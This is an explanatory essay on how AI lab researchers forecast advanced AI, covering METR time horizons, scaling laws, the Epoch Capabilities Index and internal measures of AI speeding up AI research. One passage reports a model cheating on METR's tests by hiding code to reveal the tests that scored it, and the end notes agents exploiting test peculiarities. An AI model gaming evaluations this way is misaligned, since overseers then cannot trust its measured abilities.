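# Forecasts of advanced AI by researchers at the leading laboratories, and how they guide planning

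## Who makes these forecasts, and what kind of claim each one is

Frontier laboratories, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their researchers and executives regularly publish forecasts of what AI will be able to do within a few years and how that would affect science, work and government. The companies plan around these forecasts, and they increasingly ask governments to do the same.

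A typical forecast appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that in 2027 AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a skilled person weeks. The forecast extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 3 managed about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. Over the last of those years the time horizon doubled three times, or once every four months. Favaro and Clark make their forecast on the condition "if this trend holds". At that rate, twelve hours in March 2026 becomes 96 hours a year later, more than two working weeks, and nearly 400 hours by the end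 of 2027.

Read literally, the sentence is almost true by definition, since anything that keeps doubling will eventually reach weeks. The belief that the doubling will continue could be false, and Favaro and Clark commit themselves to it elsewhere in the essay, where they describe a stall and call it unlikely. So the forecast would be wrong if, at the end of 2027, the best models still failed most tasks of about eighty hours. Checking this would require a way to measure performance on tasks that long, and METR had already put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure.

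### Where the forecasts come from

Individuals are usually a better source of probabilities than companies, which are more useful for measurements. *When AI builds itself*, an official Anthropic publication, draws on company data and feedback from seventeen people, but it attaches no probabilities to the futures it describes. A month earlier, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written about the same subject in his own newsletter. His *Automating AI Research* (2026) put the chance at about 60% that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help. The company publication says only that such a development is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

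Essays by the laboratories' leaders fall between the two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in the first person on his own website, but Anthropic released a legislative proposal alongside his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

Some forecasters used to work at the laboratories. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, now forecasts with the AI Futures Project. Neither still needs a laboratory's approval, but they presumably stopped getting first-hand knowledge of unreleased models when they left. Current staff have more recent knowledge, but they also have a commercial interest in being believed.

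The practice grew out of scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic recounts how several of its future founders noticed that the computation going into the largest models was growing tenfold a year, and in 2019 worked out the relation between scale and performance. The result was published in 2020. It made forecasting look possible because a company can plan its computation years ahead, and if ability depends on computation, ability can be projected too. By the time *Core views* appeared, Anthropic expected an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, "perhaps in the coming decade". It noted that some obstacles that had looked serious in 2019, such as logical reasoning and handling images as well as text, had since been overcome. Twelve days before *Core views*, OpenAI's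 chief executive, Sam Altman, had published OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which contains no date. Altman preferred a gradual transition, conceded that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, and thought that an AI able to speed up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly quickly.

Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024. Its abstract, reprinted in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), calls human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He extended two trends, computation and algorithmic efficiency, each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and added the gains from turning chatbots into agents that act on their own. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* followed that autumn. In 2026 the laboratories began to support such arguments with internal figures. Anthropic reported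 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour.

### What the forecasters mean by their terms

"World model" here means a forecaster's picture of how the future works. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* uses the term in much the same way when discussing what beliefs could make sense of a company's plans.

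AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but almost every author defines it differently, so two forecasters can give the same year for AGI and disagree about what will happen then. Altman's 2023 definition was AI systems "generally smarter than humans". *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), which disputes Aschenbrenner's assumptions, summarises his definition as AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above human level. The laboratories' scales for measuring AI progress also differ. Fortune (2024) compared a scale by Google DeepMind researchers, which runs from "emerging" to "superhuman" according to how AI performs against people, with one from OpenAI, which includes a level for doing the work of a whole organisation that Google DeepMind's scale lacks.

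Amodei dislikes the term and writes of "powerful AI" instead. His definition, in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, has several conditions that must hold together:

- The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and programming.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, from email to video to the internet, and it can direct laboratory equipment or robots although it has no body.
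- It works alone on tasks of hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

His short version is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The last condition depends on hardware as much as ability, so a model could meet the first three while chips were too scarce to meet the fourth. People would then argue over whether powerful AI had arrived.

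An automated AI researcher carries out AI research projects from question to result without human help. OpenAI uses the phrase for a weaker system, one that works "under human supervision". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors, each better at doing so than the last. Anthropic's definition requires only that a system autonomously design and develop its successor, not that the successor be better at AI research. The difference matters because a model could build a successor no better than itself at AI research, and the process would then stop.

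### Five kinds of claim

Clark's 60% is a forecast in the strict sense because it has a date and a probability, and events will provide evidence for or against it. A single outcome cannot refute it, since he leaves 40% for the other one, but it can favour his forecast over a rival's, or the reverse. Suppose a sceptic had said 10%. If a frontier model can train its successor by the end of 2028, Clark will have given that outcome six times the probability the sceptic did. If none can, the sceptic will have given that outcome 2.25 times the probability Clark did (90% against 40%). Clark says he would conclude from a miss that the current technology has some fundamental deficiency which people will have to invent their way around. That conclusion seems stronger than his own odds warrant, but it is unusual for a forecaster to name one at all. It is harder to decide what would count as a hit, because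 the essay begins by describing a system that "could plausibly" build its successor and ends with one that is able to train it, and an outsider could observe only the second.

In 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues instead wrote a scenario, a worked-out description of what would follow from stated assumptions. It is a month-by-month story about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents speed up its research until they surpass people at every task in the course of 2027. Critics can challenge the assumptions, or the parts to which the authors attach odds. In the story, Chinese spies steal a model in February 2027, but the absence of that theft would not refute the scenario, because the authors never claimed it would occur. They do call the leap during 2027 roughly their median guess and allow that it could go up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five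 years, so the scenario also contains a forecast. The three futures that Favaro and Clark sketch are scenarios too, ranked by likelihood but without numerical odds.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei set aside the question of timing, assumed that powerful AI arrives, and asked what the following five to ten years would bring. His predictions are therefore conditional forecasts. He thinks, for example, that the rate of major discoveries in biology, about one a year by his count, could rise tenfold or more. That forecast would be wrong if powerful AI arrived in 2028 and biologists were still making one such discovery a year in 2038, but it would be untested if powerful AI never arrived. His later *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes a tighter conditional forecast, that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws continue for another year or two. The condition could well hold without the consequence,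 because models might keep improving smoothly on every measured skill and still lack something the definition requires, such as the judgement to choose a research problem.

OpenAI's dates are a different kind of claim because they are company targets, and a company has some power over whether it meets its own targets. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced that it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It could miss a target because it moved resources elsewhere or stopped for safety reasons, as it did in the summer of 2026 when it paused part of its training for two weeks. Such a miss would be little evidence of what was technically possible. OpenAI could also meet a target by defining it generously. On September 6, 2026, it declared the intern goal met "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that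 works "under human direction" on clearly specified research jobs, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. In the same publication, it disclosed that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim to have met the goal, but it shows how much help "under human direction" can cover. Outsiders have no independent measurement to compare with OpenAI's.

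Warnings are the hardest claims to score. In January 2026 Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. It described dangers including hostile aims, misuse by terrorists or dictators, and mass unemployment, but Amodei said he didn't mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He wrote it to change what people do, and if they take precautions and the harm never comes, nobody can say whether the warning was mistaken or heeded. It would be evidence against the warning if powerful AI arrived, governments and companies did little, and years passed without serious harm. The essay also makes an ordinary forecast, giving a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. That forecast could prove wrong, but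 "decent" has no number attached, so a miss would do little to discredit him.

### How reporting blurs them

News coverage often drops the qualifiers from these forecasts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) turned Amodei's decent chance into a "strong belief" that within a year or two "we will face" a country of geniuses, while Fortune (2026), covering the same essay, kept the "may". The headline of ForkLog's *Anthropic co-founder forecasts 'self-developing AI' by 2028* left out Clark's 60% and shortened "the end of 2028" to "by 2028", which made his date up to a year earlier. Coverage sometimes presents targets as predictions. The Information called OpenAI's dates a "very specific prediction", and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* repeated a description of Altman "predicting" them. Policy positions are also overstated. In June Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging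 an industrywide pause, but the sentence in question, which Scientific American quoted in full, was that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow down or pause.

The forecasters are partly to blame. Amodei's disclaimer about likelihood appears a few pages before his statement that, if the exponential continues, the time until AI surpasses people at nearly everything "cannot possibly be more than a few years". A reporter could accurately quote that statement without its condition and present a confident prediction, or accurately quote only the disclaimer and present hardly any claim at all.

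### What insiders can see

These forecasters are worth listening to partly because they have evidence nobody else has. They use models before release. Anthropic's charts list Claude Mythos Preview once for internal access and again later for its release, and Amodei cites "how even the next few months of models are shaping up" among his grounds for expecting powerful AI soon. They also see how AI changes the work of building AI, something Anthropic says public benchmarks can't show. And they know how much computing power their company has ordered and how it is used. For example, OpenAI reported that in the week after August 7, 2026, when it put new security restrictions on its Astra model, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%, and that increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

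It is unclear how much this privileged view adds. Clark says he based his 60% estimate mainly on public information, research papers and released products, so an outsider can retrace most of his reasoning and dispute individual steps. Outsiders cannot check Amodei's remark about upcoming models in this way. They can partly check the internal figures, because the companies publish the results and some of the method but not the underlying records. In Anthropic's case, another copy of Claude judges whether a coding session succeeded. Insiders' work may also bias their forecasts. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, when it called its picture of rapid progress more likely than not and added, "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

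## Extending capability trends forward

Most of the dates in these forecasts come from taking a quantity that researchers have measured for several years and assuming it will keep growing at the same rate. The method needs a quantity that stays comparable over time and that bears on what AI can do. Scaling laws, the first of these trends, meet the first requirement much better than the second.

### Scaling laws

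A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A scaling law relates the loss to the resources that went into training. If we plot loss against computation with both axes logarithmic, models of very different sizes fall close to a straight line, which means that the loss follows a power law:

L(C) = a × C^(−α)

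C is the computation, and researchers estimate the constants a and α from smaller models. In the 2020 results, the exponent α was about 0.05, so ten times the computation multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Another tenfold increase reduces the loss by a further 11%. To keep the loss falling at a steady pace, a company therefore has to increase its computation exponentially.

The law lets a company predict a model's loss before training it, but not what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most text has little to do with any particular ability. Abilities can also appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. If one wrong step ruins a fifty-step programming job, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the job 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 61% of the time. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in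 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin similarly attributes the sudden usefulness of coding agents in late 2025 to errors on single steps becoming rare enough that handing over a well-specified job was quicker than doing it.

Forecasting AI abilities requires measuring them, and ordinary benchmarks do this poorly over long periods. Models soon score close to the maximum, and researchers replace the "saturated" benchmark with a harder one whose scores are not comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives this as the reason nobody could draw a long trend line. No single test was both easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025.

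### How METR measures a time horizon

METR grades tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) combined 66 very short tasks with two existing collections of longer ones, and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

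METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks, six times per task (about eight in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*). For each model it fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

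P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log H − log T)))

T is the time a task takes a person. METR chooses the values of H and β that best fit the model's results. When T equals H, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and therefore how far the 80% horizon is below H. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon was about four hours and the 50% horizon was at least sixteen hours.

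The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's success rate also varies widely among tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company can fix the mixed results by letting the model try again, but, as Wiblin points out, it still needs people for the tasks that the model never completes.

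METR's estimates for some of the leading models are below, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
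| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR (2026) published the figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 in January with its enlarged suite. Anthropic's figure of an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is higher than METR's but within the interval. On March 3, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, which lowered the values by up to 20%. This correction matters far less than the uncertainty shown by the intervals, since a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks of progress at the recent pace.

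### From a trend to a date

If the time horizon is H0 at time t0 and doubles every d months, then at time t it will be

H(t) = H0 × 2^((t − t0)/d)

To find when models will reach a chosen length, take the number of doublings needed and multiply by d. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of twelve hours in February 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours. The ratio is 13.9, which is 3.8 doublings. The date depends on which doubling time one uses:

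| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Date for a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's fit to models since 2024 | January 2027 |
| 4 months | the figure forecasters now usually quote | May 2027 |
| 131 days | METR's fit to models since 2023 | June 2027 |
| 7 months | METR's rounded figure for models since 2019 | April 2028 |

So the choice of fitting period alone moves the date by fifteen months. Rounding also affects it, since METR's unrounded figure for the whole series, 196 days, gives February 2028 instead of April.

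It isn't obvious which period to use. One argument for a recent period is that training changed in 2024, when companies began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. A trend that includes GPT-2 averages over methods nobody uses any more. But a fit to recent models rests on few points, and people chose 2024 as the break after seeing the data. The fit is also sensitive to which tasks are used. When METR changed its task suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for older models fell (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and those for recent ones rose (by 55% for GPT-5). The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, though METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models in that comparison.

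Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to make this choice in her own forecast in January 2026. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 made her forecast look too cautious.

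The starting point is uncertain too. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, then with a four-month doubling time the horizon reaches a working month in October 2027. If it was 66 hours, the top of the interval, it does so in July 2026. This single measurement adds another fifteen months of uncertainty.

### Running out of hard tasks

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks the model could not do. METR can only locate the 50% point on its curve if the model succeeds at tasks on one side of it and fails at tasks on the other. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) quotes METR's David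 Rein as saying that the estimate is "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A different problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. The model's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such runs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR did not consider any of these values reliable. If time horizons double every four months, that range spans a year and a half of progress.

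In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November and used much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The update supports the forecasters on the kind of task they had been extrapolating, and it gives sceptics better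 evidence than before that models lag on other kinds.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI has a second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about forty benchmarks in different fields instead of relying on one suite of tasks. A statistical model assigns each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, so researchers can compare two AI models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Researchers can also add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate. However, the points have no meaning outside the index, so a manager can't work out from a ten-point rise what she can now delegate.

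Wiblin would choose this index if he could look at only one number. He reads it as rising at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's own analysis dates the change to April 2024 and finds a smaller speedup, of about 90%. The pace has been fairly steady since then, at 14 or 15 points a year by Epoch AI's count. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. So the index supports the view that progress sped up in 2024, but it doesn't show the further jump in early 2026 that METR's chart seemed to show.

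The two measures can be roughly converted into each other. According to the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. Fifteen points a year would then mean a doubling every four months, which is the rate forecasters quote. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the conversion comes from the same models whose horizons it reproduces. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, applied the conversion to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That may be right, but it assumes that the conversion still holds beyond the lengths METR could measure, which nobody has checked.

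Anthropic's version of the index may also show a newer acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. With those models included, METR estimated that the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't do much with this estimate yet. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also points out that this pace is measured by scores on well-specified tests.

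### Clean tasks and messy work

Most work is not well specified. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin uses METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones to argue that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A program can score every METR task, which limits how open-ended a task can be. The tasks involve no colleagues or competitors and seldom require economising on a scarce resource, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes.

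METR accepts most of the premises. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. But it distinguishes the level of ability from the rate of growth. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method, with less robust data, to areas including self-driving and ordinary computer use, and reports similar exponential trends there with very different horizons. On this view, messiness delays the date without changing the trend. If horizons on real work were 32 times shorter than on the benchmark, models would need five more doublings to make up the difference, which would take 20 months at the recent pace and almost three years at the slower one.

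This reply works only if the ratio stays constant, and Naam thinks it is growing. He compared the horizons implied by the Epoch index with figures from inside two companies. At 80% success, he puts the real horizon at about 16 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

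The rate of progress depends a good deal on the level of reliability required. In its November update, OpenAI estimated that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. At that low level of reliability, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. These figures and Naam's could both be right if agents improved a lot on long tasks but kept failing at a persistent share of short ones. Improvement on long tasks is useful to a laboratory that wants agents to speed up supervised research, but removing the supervisors would require fewer failures on short tasks, and Naam's figures are discouraging on that point. Neither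 set of figures is as clean as a benchmark, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may well choose harder ones as the agents improve.

### Which humans set the clock

METR's human testers are skilled, but they start each task with no knowledge of the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Wiblin suggests that someone who works with the same code every day might need as little as a tenth of the time, and an employer would be replacing that person. If the factor is ten, a model with a twelve-hour horizon can do about 72 minutes of an experienced employee's work, and every projected date comes 3.3 doublings later, or 13 months at the recent pace.

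Again, the trend holds if the factor is the same for tasks of every length. It may not be, since knowing a project probably helps more with a week's work than with ten minutes' work. In that case, growth measured against newcomers would overstate growth measured against staff.

Witkin's other complaint is that METR's sample of people is very small and biased. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much uncertainty in the human completion times could affect the results. It allowed for failed attempts and for tasks with few or no successes. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in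 either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects human time as a measure of difficulty. His objection has some merit, since a pocket calculator instantly does sums that would take a person all afternoon, and no one would extrapolate from that. But METR's measure only requires that success fall fairly regularly as human time rises for the models and tasks tested, and in METR's data it does. METR also excludes jobs that are long only because they repeat something short, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. Marcus's objection is stronger against people who apply the result to other kinds of work.

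### Whether the growth will last

Exponential growth in the real world usually ends, often in an S-curve that rises steeply and then levels off. METR says that it has seen no slowing, so an S-curve fits the data poorly, and that the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that any estimate of the ceiling would be guesswork. That is a good reason not to publish an S-curve, but it gives little reason to believe there is no ceiling nearby. In the standard S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time is only about 11% longer than at the start. An increase of that size, from 131 days to 146, for example, would stay within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. If horizons were going to level off at 120 hours, the chart up to Claude Opus 4.6 would have looked much as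 it did, even though models would never reach a horizon of one working month.

Forecasters can reply, as Wiblin does, that people have wrongly predicted for years that progress would stall. That record deserves some weight, but the growth came from more than one source. Companies first made models larger and then added reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who extends the trend is betting that whatever is needed next will arrive on time.

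The physical inputs are easier to examine. Companies could increase the computation they used for reinforcement learning very quickly because it started as a small share of the total. Once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total does. Wiblin estimates that the world's available AI computation grows about threefold a year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20% a year. The remaining factor of 2.5 has to come from better chips and from shifting more of the existing production to AI, and that shift has a limit. He also notes that the rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, had risen by half since December 2025, which suggests that demand was already growing faster than supply. Data centres also need electricity, and power plants and grid connections can take years to build.

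The usual answer to this is money and efficiency. Wiblin estimated that the industry would invest about $600 billion in 2026 and would eventually need about the same amount in annual revenue to justify it. In July he expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of over $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, far short of $600 billion but growing fast. Better algorithms also get more out of each chip, and Aschenbrenner projected that they would contribute as much progress as increases in computation. AI may speed up the search for such algorithms, which could steepen the trend.

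Knowing what caused the recent acceleration would help in extending the trend. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration at Anthropic to faster growth in spending and other inputs, while METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of it. If the economists are right, progress should slow when spending growth does. In the simplest case, where horizons depend only on computation and its growth rate halves, a doubling time of four months becomes eight, and the example's date for reaching a horizon of one working month moves from May 2027 to August 2028.

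## What laboratories measure about AI doing AI research

METR and the economists disagree about how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from AI's help with research. Settling this requires evidence from inside the companies, some of which Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish in 2026. They counted code, asked staff how much more they produced with AI, gave models research tasks and rated how much of the work AI led. The resulting multiples range from less than 2 to 52, mainly because they measure different things. For example, a model that makes one program run 52 times faster may not even double the rate at which a company's models improve.

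### Counting code

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, launched in February 2025. By May 2026, its share was over 80%. This figure counts only lines that went into production. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic's attribution system misses some of Claude's work and other programs generated some of the remaining code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

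The share of lines Claude writes is a poor measure of speed, because an engineer could have Claude type every line and still finish no sooner. The amount of code is more informative. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, its part alone would be 6.4 times what an engineer merged in 2024, and it's hard to believe that Anthropic had six times as much equally valuable work waiting.

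Measuring an AI's work by how long a person would have taken can exaggerate its value. In one of Anthropic's own examples, from April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made a class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had put this work off because it lacked the time, so it presumably valued the result at less than four years of an engineer's salary. Extra code also needs checking, and human review has become a bottleneck at the company. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change. When it ran this reviewer over its past code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

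OpenAI mostly measures how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. These figures measure spending and would be the same if the agents achieved little. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown a lot.

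Another OpenAI measure may be better evidence because it doesn't rely on researchers' estimates of their own productivity, though it covers only troubleshooting. Researchers posted fewer and fewer requests for technical help in one of the company's main internal channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with stuck experiments. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people.

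### Asking the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people across its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. It told them to consider only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which leaves out most of the extra low-value work that inflates the code count. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully and because earlier METR research had found developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, raises the same difficulty.

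By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These numbers came from interviews and informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

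Even a careful respondent would struggle with the question, because it requires imagining today's work without AI. One Anthropic employee said in the spring that they had not written any code for about five months, and people in that position have little recent experience to compare with. Some will also have taken on projects they would never have attempted without AI, so they have no sensible way to say how long the work would have taken them.

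### Tasks with a score

Laboratories can measure performance on a fixed task without relying on anyone's estimate. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

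Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speedup as a real-world training speedup, because the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have presumably already removed the easy inefficiencies from the code that trains Claude. The models can be fairly compared with each other because they all started from the same code, but the comparison with people is looser, since a researcher with a week would probably get well past the fourfold speedup expected in a working day. Still, in eleven months Claude went from slightly worse than what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far better on this one task.

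In April 2026 Anthropic described a project that gave its agents much more freedom. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers measure success by how much of a gap a method closes:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would give a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would give 79.4%. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97%, using 800 hours in total and about $18,000 of computation. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and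 shared their findings with one another.

The agents worked about ten times as many hours as the two people, if each person worked a forty-hour week. That hardly matters to a company, which can buy 800 agent-hours for $18,000 but could not hire researchers at that rate. A more serious weakness is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents with an automatic score and hundreds of hours can try many ideas and keep the ones that score best, some of which may work only because of peculiarities in the test.

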